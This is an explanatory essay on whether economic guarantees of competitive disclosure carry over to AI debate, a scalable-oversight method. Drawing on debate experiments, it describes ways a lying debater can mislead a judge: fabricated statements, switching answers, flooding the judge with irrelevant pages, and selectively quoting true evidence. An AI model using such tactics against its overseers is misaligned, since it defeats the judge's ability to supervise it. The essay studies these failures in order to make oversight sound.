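# Do the Economic Guarantees of Competitive Disclosure Hold for AI Debate?

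## What do economists mean by full revelation, and what is AI debate?

A disclosure game is an economic model in which informed people choose which true evidence to show a decision maker and which to withhold. AI debate is a proposed method for training and overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge and training rewards the winner. The two have much the same structure because in both, the parties with a stake in the decision know more than whoever makes it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that when such parties can prove what they say and have sufficiently opposed interests, even an unsophisticated decision maker can reach the right decision. Supporters of AI debate hope for a similar result.

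### A seller with test reports

Suppose an independent laboratory has tested a furnace for fuel use, noise, safety and working life, and has written a report on each. The seller has all four reports, and the customer cannot test anything. The seller can show the customer any of the reports and withhold the rest. Every report shown is genuine, because a forgery would be easy to expose and would ruin the shop. The customer reads what the seller shows and decides whether to buy.

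Economists call the seller the sender and the customer the receiver. The state of the world is the fact that matters to the decision, which here is how good the furnace is. Each side's payoff is what it gains or loses from the decision. The seller earns a commission whether the furnace is good or bad, but the customer has to live with the furnace they buy.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a similar scene. A furnace salesman displays a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every figure on the chart can be accurate, but the salesman can leave out any competing models that cost even less.

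An older, formal version appears in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), where a seller has N pieces of data about a product, written x = (x₁, …, x_N). The seller reports a set S of possible values that must contain x, so the report can be as vague as the seller likes but can't be false. If the furnace turns 91 percent of its fuel into heat, the seller may report "91 percent" or "at least 85 percent", but not "at least 95 percent". The seller may also say nothing, which amounts to letting S contain every possible value. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws might enforce this constraint in practice.

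A message that a sender can send only if it is true is a verifiable claim, or hard evidence. Its opposite is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, explains that the set of messages a sender can choose from depends on the state of the world with hard evidence but not with cheap talk. The owner of a bad furnace can therefore use cheap talk to say "this is a superb furnace" as easily as the owner of a good one.

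Cheap talk can still inform the listener if the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill and does not know whether an applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, Rayco can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing. A certificate from an exam that only high-ability people pass would inform Rayco, because Sally could not produce one if her ability were low.

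### Naive and skeptical receivers

A sender with hard evidence can withhold it but cannot lie about it, so much depends on how the receiver interprets silence. The laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) illustrates the possible interpretations. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports the number truthfully or reports nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the true number, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the true number.

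Suppose the number is 2 and the sender skips, so the receiver sees a blank screen. A naive receiver takes evidence at face value and does not ask why other evidence is missing. This receiver still considers all five numbers equally likely and would naturally guess their average, 3. A skeptical receiver infers that withheld evidence is unfavourable to whoever withheld it. A sender who profits from high guesses is unlikely to hide a 5, so the skeptical receiver guesses low, and in the extreme case guesses 1.

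The naive receiver is right to believe what the sender shows, because everything shown in this game is true. The receiver's only mistake is about what the sender withholds. Jin and colleagues mention cities that send restaurants a hygiene scorecard and let the owner decide whether to post it. A naive diner who sees no card assumes the kitchen is average, while a skeptical diner wonders about the score.

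### Equilibrium and full revelation

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the number game, suppose the sender reports every number and the receiver interprets silence as a 1. A sender who holds a 2 would do worse by going silent, because the guess would fall from 2 to 1. A sender who holds a 1 gets the same guess either way. The receiver always guesses correctly, so they can't do better either. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

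They also produce full revelation, an outcome in which the receiver decides as if fully informed of everything the senders know. The definition depends only on the decision, so in Milgrom's formal version the salesman counts as disclosing fully if the customer buys exactly as much as they would have bought after seeing all of x, even if he withheld a few irrelevant reports. Full revelation is also limited to what the senders know. If neither the seller nor the laboratory noticed a crack in the furnace, the customer can have full revelation and still buy a cracked furnace.

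Equilibrium alone does not guarantee full revelation. Milgrom points out that his sales game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural, because a buyer with a precise and truthful report would surely use it. He instead requires a sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must draw a sensible conclusion from any report, even an unexpected one, and act on it. Any claim that the truth comes out "in equilibrium" therefore needs to specify which equilibrium.

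So far there has been one sender. Courts have two. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the case of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025)

[Correction: the last sentence above, beginning "*Persuasion with Verifiable Information*", is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.]

In an example from *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a prosecutor tries to win a conviction by presenting only the evidence that points to guilt. Defence counsel can likewise present only the evidence that points to innocence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies games of this type, in which several biased senders cannot lie outright but choose what to disclose. The senders may be biased in the same direction or in opposite directions. Their payoffs are strictly opposed, or zero-sum,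 when one gains from the decision whatever the other loses.

### The debate game

People train AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce, and AI debate is meant for cases where the output is too hard for people to judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might a criticism of that criticism. The paper proposes letting the exchange continue until it reaches a point that a person can settle.

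The difficulty has since become more practical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes autonomous agents working on tasks whose goals are too fuzzy to check without human judgement, and producing more output than even an expert could easily evaluate in full. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how to use capable AI systems to help people supervise those same systems.

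The simplest version of the debate game has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximizes its probability of winning.

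The fifth rule is simple arithmetic. If one agent wins with probability p, the other wins with probability 1 − p. These add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing what either agent prefers.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so it does not cover everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. But if both agents choose their best move at each step, the end of that line is evidence about the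 whole tree. An agent that changes its answer midway, for example to Hawaii, has conceded and should lose.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, unlike lawyers in a courtroom, who are assigned their sides. Debate is mainly a training exercise, and once training is over, users can take an agent's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

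The case for debate then depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, that self-play (training a system against copies of itself) comes close to such an equilibrium and stays there, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without the safeguard. They also prove a theorem about how much optimal play could expand what an idealized judge can decide.

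*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalizing or analysing it. This is a little harsh, since the 2018 paper includes numbered rules and a theorem. But the theorem assumes optimal play and a suitable judge, and it is still only a hope that the agents' rewards will lead them to behave honestly before a fallible human. The comparison with disclosure theory is useful because that theory deals with the step from rewards to honest behaviour.

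### How the two line up

| Disclosure game | AI debate |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Correct answer |
| Senders | Debaters |
| Verifiable evidence | Statements that the judge can check |
| Receiver | Judge |
| Equilibrium | Behaviour that training produces |

The third row is the loosest fit, because nothing in the five rules prevents a debater from making a false statement. Alice could have invented the passport problem. Irving and colleagues do require something like hard evidence in one case. When a question involves more material than the judge can read, such as a vast image or the whole internet, the debaters reveal small pieces of it, and the method works only if the debaters cannot fake those pieces. They note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The last row is also a loose fit, because an equilibrium is a property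 of strategies in theory, and training may not produce those strategies.

The economic argument draws on five conditions, and AI debate must either meet each one or find a substitute for it:

1. Claims are verifiable. A sender can hide evidence but cannot fake it, so in a debate something must keep false statements from passing as true ones.
2. Advocates are informed. Between them, the debaters must know the facts that settle the question, including the facts that would expose a wrong answer.
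3. Payoffs are strictly opposed. Whatever hurts one debater's case must help the other's, so that one of them always has a reason to bring it up.
4. The receiver can use the evidence. A judge who sees the decisive statement must also recognize what follows from it.
5. Play is in equilibrium. Each debater must actually use its best available strategy against the other, which for AI systems means that training has to find it.

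## Why do opposed advocates bring out the truth in the economic model?

Suppose the laboratory sums up its reports on the furnace in a single grade of 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the best, and the customer initially thinks each grade is equally likely. The seller and a rival shop owner both know the grade. The seller wants the customer's estimate of it to be as high as possible, and the rival wants it to be as low as possible. Each can prove any true statement about the grade. If the grade is 2, for example, either could prove "exactly 2", "at least 2" or "at most 2", but not "exactly 3".

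The naive customer averages the grades that the evidence doesn't rule out, so with no evidence the estimate is 2. As *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes Milgrom and Roberts's model, the senders' reports can be vague but not false, like those of Milgrom's seller.

### One seller and no rival

Without the rival, if the furnace is a 3, the seller proves it and the customer's estimate is 3. If it is a 2, the seller does best by proving "at least 2", which leaves 2 and 3 as possibilities, so the estimate is 2.5. If it is a 1, nothing the seller could prove would raise the estimate, so the seller says nothing and the estimate stays at 2. The naive customer overestimates every furnace except the best, and overestimates the worst one most.

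A skeptical customer can infer more from a seller's silence. A seller with a 3 would have proved it, so the furnace must be a 1 or a 2. But if customers took silence to mean "1 or 2", a seller with a 2 would prove "at least 2" instead, so a silent seller's furnace must be a 1. Similarly, "at least 2" must mean exactly 2, because a seller with a 3 would have proved that. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling.

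Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples as an example. If a seller says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. More generally, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Grossman concludes that, in this setting, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because even a monopolist discloses everything voluntarily.

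Milgrom proves much the same result with an argument about averages. The seller can always prove the exact grade, so in equilibrium no furnace gets an estimate below its true grade. And a customer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average. If no estimate is too low and the average is right, no estimate can be too high either. The argument doesn't apply to the naive customer, whose estimates of 2, 2.5 and 3 average 2.5, while the true grades average 2.

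Unraveling requires the customer to know that the seller knows the grade, that the seller wants a high estimate, and that a seller with a 3 could have proved it. If the seller secretly earns more on another model and wants this one to look bad, silence suggests a high grade, but a skeptical customer will infer a low one. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) note in *Disclosure and Choice* that Grossman and Milgrom both assume a sender who definitely has the information, and that much of the later literature adds features that stop the unraveling. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do.

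### What the rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and found that whether it does depends on the receiver. If the receiver is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary, because unraveling can reveal the information even with one sender. If the receiver is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, the receiver may need neither sophistication nor prior knowledge.

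Suppose the rival is back and the customer is still naive. If the furnace is a 2 and the seller has proved "at least 2", the customer's estimate is 2.5. The rival wants a lower estimate and can get it by proving "exactly 2", or by proving "at most 2", which leaves only 2 when combined with the seller's statement. If the rival goes first and proves "at most 2", hoping for an estimate of 1.5, the seller has a reason to respond with "at least 2". If the furnace is a 1, the rival proves it, and if it is a 3, the seller does. The estimates are as follows.

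| True grade | Seller alone, naive customer | Seller alone, skeptical customer | Seller and rival, naive customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The naive customer does no more thinking in the last column than in the first, and does not need to know what each side wants, or even that anyone has a motive.

The same argument works for any number of grades. Let u(a) be the seller's payoff from a decision a, so that with strictly opposed payoffs the rival's is −u(a). Let a* be the right decision, and suppose the customer is about to make some other decision a. If u(a) is less than u(a*), the seller gains by proving the truth, and if it is greater, the rival does. A mistake can survive only if u(a) equals u(a*), because then neither side gains by correcting it. That never happens with the furnace, since every change in the estimate helps one side and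 hurts the other. So if the two senders' strategies lead to a wrong estimate, one of them could gain by changing strategy, and they are not in equilibrium.

The theorem, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that full revelation is the only equilibrium if in every state some sender wants that state to be known. Strictly opposed payoffs are one way to meet this condition. Milgrom and Roberts mention another, in which the decision maker tries to advance the parties' own interests. If the decision maker wants to maximize the parties' total payoff, any mistake lowers that total, so at least one party loses and has a reason to speak.

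In the first version of their paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica call the preference conditions behind the theorem restrictive. That seems fair for most markets, where competing firms usually share some interests. But someone who sets the advocates' rewards may be able to give them opposed interests.

### The right decision and the whole truth

The customer can make the right decision without learning everything. Suppose the customer is only deciding whether to buy a furnace, and should buy if its grade is 2 or 3. The seller of a 2 proves "at least 2" and makes the sale. The rival could add that the grade is exactly 2, but gains nothing by doing so because the customer would buy anyway. The customer therefore buys the right furnace without knowing whether it is a 2 or a 3.

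This still counts as full revelation as defined earlier, although many economists reserve the term for cases where the receiver learns the state. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, uses a separate term, "receiver-efficient", for outcomes in which the receiver does as well as with complete information. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that when the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, they almost always learn enough from zero-sum competition to choose the best one. But the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium only if each state calls for a different action.

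The gap matters if the customer later uses the same evidence for another purpose. A customer who wants to resell the furnace should set the asking price according to whether it is a 2 or a 3, but the contest over whether to buy it did not reveal which.

### The result as a guarantee

The result is simpler to state when there are only two possible answers. The seller wins if the customer buys, and the rival wins if the customer doesn't. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If the truth favours buying and the seller proves it, the customer buys, whatever the rival says.

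A player's security level is the payoff the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Here the seller's security level is 1. No equilibrium can give the seller less than that, because the seller would switch to proving the truth. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the rival gets no more than 0. The side that the truth favours therefore wins in every equilibrium.

With three grades, either side can stop the other from moving the estimate past the truth. If the furnace is a 2, the seller can keep the estimate from falling below 2 by proving it is exactly 2, and the rival can keep it from rising above 2 with the same proof. So neither can do better than 2 against a sensible opponent.

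Because the guarantee rests on security levels, the favoured seller does not need to predict its rival's strategy, and the rival does not need to be rational. Speaking order does not matter either, as long as both get a turn, because nothing the rival says later can make a proof false. But the guarantee does require the favoured seller to have a proof and the customer to act on it.

Ravindran and Cui use the same reasoning for senders who do not yet know the truth. In their example, a politician is about to vote on a bill, and lobbyists commission reports on whether climate change is a serious threat. Each lobbyist could commission a report that settles the question, and the game is zero-sum. In any equilibrium, each lobbyist therefore does exactly as well, on average, as they would if the politician learned the truth.

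A guarantee that holds only on average doesn't ensure that the politician learns the truth. Suppose a lobbyist's payoff is the probability that the politician assigns to the threat being real, which starts at one half. With no report, the payoff is one half. With a conclusive report, it is 1 or 0 with equal chances, which also averages one half. No lobbyist gains by commissioning a report, so an equilibrium exists in which the politician learns nothing. Ravindran and Cui treat this as a knife-edge case that depends on the payoff rising linearly with the politician's belief. If the lobbyists care about a yes-or-no vote, and the right vote depends on whether the threat is real, the politician learns the truth in every equilibrium.

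A lobbyist who already knows that the threat is real does not face the tie, because proving it raises the lobbyist's payoff from one half to 1.

### What happens without each assumption

In the earlier example, the furnace is a 2, and the seller has just proved "at least 2" to a naive customer, who estimates 2.5. Three different changes to the example would leave that estimate unchanged.

Suppose first that the rival cannot prove "exactly 2", or anything else that rules out a 3. Perhaps the laboratory released the full grade only to the seller, and the rival saw it but has no copy. The rival knows the truth, wants the customer to know it, and can do nothing about it. (Letting senders lie at a cost weakens proof in another way, and there too Vaccari finds that the guarantee fails under reasonable restrictions on the receiver's beliefs.)

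Or suppose that the rival could get a certificate for any true statement but does not know the furnace's grade. For all the rival knows, the grade might be a 3, with nothing to expose. The rival therefore does not know which fact to prove and leaves the seller's evidence unanswered. Ben-Porath and colleagues study a challenger who may or may not have evidence, a possibility that matters a good deal for AI debaters.

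Finally, suppose the rival knows the grade and can prove it, but gains from a high estimate, as the furnace's manufacturer might. Both senders are happy with an estimate of 2.5, so neither will disclose anything that lowers it. If the furnace were a 1, both would stay silent and the naive customer would estimate 2, just as with one seller. Adding ten more senders with the same interest would not change these estimates.

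A skeptical customer would correctly estimate 2 in all three cases, provided the customer knew that the seller knew the exact grade and could have proved a 3 if the grade were 3. So either a skeptical customer or a strong rival can be enough to bring out the truth without the other. Milgrom and Roberts also describe settings where the receiver needs both skepticism and a strong rival.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied how much speakers in these games must be able to prove. They looked for inference rules that lead the decision maker to full and correct conclusions even when she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows that their preferences conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little.

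A variation on the furnace example shows how. Suppose the seller can name a grade but can't prove anything, while the rival can prove one true statement of the form "the grade is not 3" (or not 2, or not 1). The customer accepts the grade the seller names unless the rival disproves it, in which case the customer estimates 1. If the furnace is a 2 and the seller says "3", the rival disproves it and the estimate is 1. If the seller says "2", the rival can't disprove it and the estimate is 2. The seller of a 2 therefore tells the truth. So does the seller of a 3, and the seller of a 1 gets an estimate of 1 whatever they say.

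This arrangement needs both the rival and the rule. Without the rival, the customer hears only unproven claims from a seller who always wants a high estimate. With the rival but without the rule, a naive customer ignores the seller's unproven claim, sees proof that the grade is not 3, and estimates 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, observes that evidence gives statements an intrinsic meaning, which can interact in surprising ways with the meaning that listeners read into them. Taken literally, "not 3" leaves both 1 and 2 open. The customer can infer that the furnace is a 2 because the seller said so and the rival, who had every reason to disprove it, did not.

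### What each advocate must be able to show alone

Gentzkow and Kamenica ask more broadly when competition is certain not to reveal less than collusion would, whatever the senders want. In their model, the senders start with no private information and choose at the same time which tests to run. The tests are free, and everyone sees the results.

Their answer is a condition on the available tests that they call Blackwell-connectedness, after the statistician David Blackwell's way of ranking information. The condition holds if, whatever tests the other senders choose, each sender can alone raise the total information to any richer level that all the senders together could have produced.

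The proof is similar to the furnace argument. Suppose collusion would reveal more than some equilibrium does. Colluding senders choose what is best for them as a group, so at least one sender must prefer the richer information. Under the condition, that sender could have gained by supplying the missing information alone, so the supposed equilibrium was not an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that the condition is necessary, because without it competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences.

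This result only compares competition with collusion, and it is weaker than the Milgrom and Roberts theorem. If all the senders prefer the receiver to be uninformed, they may reveal nothing whether they compete or collude. In the first version of the paper, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome when two senders have completely opposed preferences, provided that their payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the receiver's beliefs.

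When the condition fails, competition can lead to less disclosure, as in this example with two drug companies. For any given consumer, each company's drug has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective, independently of the other. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if they think it has more than a 50 percent chance of being highly effective. Each company either discloses nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its drug is highly effective for them. The table gives each company's share of all consumers, with company 1 first.

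| | Company 2 discloses nothing | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 discloses nothing** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Company 1 discloses** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

When neither company discloses, the cautious half of consumers buy nothing and the companies split the other half. If only company 1 discloses, 20 percent of consumers learn that its drug works well for them and buy it, which gives company 1 a share of 0.20. The other 80 percent learn that it doesn't. Half of them always buy something, so they buy from company 2, which gets a share of 0.40.

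Company 1 therefore does better by disclosing nothing, whether company 2 stays silent (0.25 against 0.20) or discloses (0.40 against 0.34). The same is true for company 2, so both stay silent and consumers learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, both would have disclosed and each would have had 0.34.

These companies differ from the seller and the rival in two ways. Their payoffs are not strictly opposed, since their combined share ranges from 0.50 to 0.68, and neither can reveal anything about the other's drug. Removing the second difference alone would make full revelation an equilibrium. If company 1 could disclose how well company 2's drug works, it would, because that would raise its own share from 0.25 to 0.40. Company 2 would do the same in return.

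Senders can also fail to inform the receiver because each can reveal only part of what the receiver needs. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, each firm can reveal at most one of two relevant facts. All the firms would like the public to know both facts, but they would rather the public knew neither than only one. Silence is then an equilibrium, because a firm that spoke alone would leave the public knowing only one fact, which is the outcome all the firms like least. If any firm could reveal both facts, the public would learn both.

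Strictly opposed payoffs do not make up for missing evidence either. Ravindran and Cui find that when senders can choose from only very few experiments, zero-sum competition can leave the receiver with less information than if the senders had not competed. But a version of their result that opposed senders reveal the truth still holds even if each sender has only one kind of experiment, as long as they can repeat it as often as they like, as a company might enlarge a clinical trial.

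Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that senders move simultaneously. If senders take turns, each may stay silent for fear that disclosing something will prompt further disclosures that leave it worse off. In a zero-sum contest between two answers, a sender with a decisive proof has no reason to fear this, because no later disclosure can overturn the proof.

### No advocate can drown out another

So far, the worst thing a sender could do was say nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that this is an assumption, writing that their model implicitly rules out a sender who can "drown out the information provided by others, say by sending many useless messages." Formally, a larger set of signals is always at least as informative as any part of it. They suggest picturing a receiver who can process any amount of information without effort and draws the correct conclusion from all of it.

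Real customers have limited time to read. Suppose the rival hands over a one-page certificate that the furnace is exactly a 2, and the seller replies with 10,000 pages of accurate but irrelevant test data. If the pages are mixed together and the customer reads 20 at random, the chance of reading the certificate is about 0.2 percent. The rival can no longer guarantee an estimate of 2, even though the certificate is true, the seller has told no lies, and the rival also has any information the seller withheld.

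A skeptical customer who takes the 10,000 pages as a bad sign can't be confident of that without knowing how many pages an honest seller of a good furnace would produce.

Even without any flooding, some evidence takes a lot of effort to understand. Grossman limits this part of his analysis to claims that take almost no effort to communicate or verify. He gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand the contribution properly. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is quick to say but hard to verify.

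*Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models a receiver for whom attention takes effort, and shows that the receiver may not use all the information even when both senders offer it. But when attention takes more effort, this can lead the senders to offer better information.

Milgrom considers a harder limit, where the buyer can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favourable. If the customer can absorb only two of the laboratory's four original reports, the seller shows the best two, and the customer can infer only that the other two are no better than the worse of the two shown. The skeptical customer is not systematically fooled, but does not find out how bad the missing reports are. Milgrom's model has a single seller, so it leaves open whose reports the customer would see if a rival also wanted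 to show two.

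## What can count as verifiable evidence when a language model makes the claims?

The economic guarantee depends on the fact that the seller of a grade 2 furnace can't prove "exactly 3". But a language model can write "the laboratory graded this furnace 3" whatever the grade is, and can invent a test report to support it. Everything a debater writes is therefore cheap talk unless something outside the text distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

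### Why words alone are not enough

Suppose Alice argues that a furnace is safe and Bob argues that it is unsafe. Both know the truth and care only about winning, and each can write anything up to a length limit. The judge's verdict depends only on the transcript.

Alice has the same sentences available whether the furnace is safe or unsafe, and so does Bob. The judge sees only the transcript, so a given transcript leads to each verdict with the same probability in both cases. A win is always worth 1 and a loss 0. Alice and Bob therefore play the same game whether the furnace is safe or not.

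That game is zero-sum and has a finite number of possible transcripts, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. According to the theorem, there is a number v, called the value of the game, such that Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that holds her to at most v. In every equilibrium, then, Alice wins with probability exactly v. If v is 0.7, the judge says "safe" 70 percent of the time when the furnace is safe, and also 70 percent of the time when it is unsafe. If the two cases are equally likely, the judge's accuracy is

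½ × v + ½ × (1 − v) = ½.

If the furnace is safe with some other probability p, the accuracy is pv + (1 − p)(1 − v). This is never higher than the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the accuracy the judge would get by ignoring the debate and always choosing the more likely answer.

The argument holds even if the judge is good at spotting contradictions and knows both debaters' strategies. When the furnace is unsafe, Alice can still say whatever she would have said about a safe one and answer each objection the same way. More rounds or cross-examination would not help, because the longer debate could also go the same way in both cases. Vaccari notes a corresponding result in economics, that senders with conflicting interests transmit no information when they can lie without effort or penalty. Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie must therefore rest on something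 besides the debaters' words.

Real debaters might not fit the assumptions. A model that is bad at inventing consistent falsehoods, or that retains some preference for honesty, may argue differently when it is wrong, and the judge could learn from the difference. But training that rewards only winning tends to remove that difference. The judge may also already know something about furnaces, which counts as information from outside the transcript.

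### Advisers who partly agree

In some economic models, cheap talk from two advisers does lead to full revelation, but those advisers' preferences differ from Alice's and Bob's. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that full revelation is usually possible when a decision has more than one dimension, even if the advisers' conflict of interest is very large.

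The 1999 draft of Battaglini's paper opens with the US House of Representatives debating the Clean Air Act in 1977, when the car industry and environmentalists both knew more than the legislators. To simplify, suppose the industry wants the same health outcome as the legislators but more jobs, while the environmentalists want the same number of jobs but better health. The legislators can then believe the industry only about health and the environmentalists only about jobs. The industry has no reason to lie, because its report affects only health, where it agrees with the legislators. The same is true of the environmentalists and jobs.

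The construction fails if the two advisers' ideal outcomes lie on a single line through the decision maker's own. Two debaters arguing over one verdict are in that position, because there is no second dimension on which either agrees with the judge. Battaglini finds that fully revealing equilibria can exist in one dimension, but that they don't survive a small chance of error by the advisers, at least when both are strongly biased. Lai, Lim and Wang, in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, cite Ambrus and Takahashi's objection to the multidimensional result, which is that if only some states are possible, a lie can combine with the other adviser's report to describe an impossible one, and the decision maker then has to believe something arbitrary.

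Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied advisers who may be biased in the same direction. Suppose both want more spending than the decision maker does, and the decision maker follows the lower recommendation. If one adviser is honest, the other can't raise spending by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it. But as Battaglini points out, the two could agree to exaggerate together. Strictly opposed debaters would never agree to this, but they also lack the shared interests that make cheap talk informative.

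### Evidence that debaters can only select

One way to tie a debate to the truth is to give the debaters fixed evidence that they can show but not alter. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018, in an early experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six of an image's nonzero pixels. Before the debates, the researchers trained it on randomly chosen pixels, and it recognised 48.2 percent of digits from four such pixels and 59.4 percent from six.

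Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the experiment tested near-optimal play, not whether training would find it. For each image, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any fooled the judge.

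| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment to one digit helped a great deal because it stopped a liar from switching to whichever wrong digit best fitted the pixels already revealed.

The judge was a naive receiver. It had learned from random pixels, so it did not consider why the debaters chose the ones they showed. The honest debater still won most of the time, as the economic theory suggests. The failures also fit the theory. The liars succeeded mostly by claiming an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater knew that a pixel was black where an 8 would have a white one, which would have exposed the lie, but it could not prove this because the rules allowed debaters to show only nonzero pixels.

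### Quotations that software can check

For text, researchers have used quotations in much the same way. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held debates about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which were highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the quotations in each round could reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story. Because the stories were fictional, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

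Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, automated the check for debates between language models. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified only if it matches exactly. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge is also told that text in ordinary quotation marks counts as unverified, which stops a debater from passing off an invented line as a verified quotation by putting it in quotation marks.

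The more recent *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) goes further, using code to remove any quotation that does not appear as one continuous stretch of the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and typography. The code also removes quotations shorter than two words or eight characters. It then blocks any assertion left without a valid quotation, and no model can override it.

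A quotation that passes such a check is hard evidence only that certain words appear in a certain document, not that they are true or that they support the debater's claim. Suppose a laboratory report says, "The furnace passed the safety test after we replaced the valve." The seller can quote "The furnace passed the safety test", and the software will verify it. The economic argument relies on the rival to quote the rest, which works if the rival has room to do so and the judge sees why the valve matters. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round, which also kept either from burying the other's evidence.

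Everything a debater writes around the quotations is still cheap talk, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it. In the fact-checking system, a second model therefore has to confirm that the quotations establish the whole claim and that it has checked their context. Unlike the text match, this step depends on a model's judgement.

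### One small claim that the judge can check

Many questions have no document to quote from. For these, the judge can check one small claim at the end of the debate, and the debaters can argue about which claim it should be. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob has to expose the error to a judge who can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but won't count all the primes.

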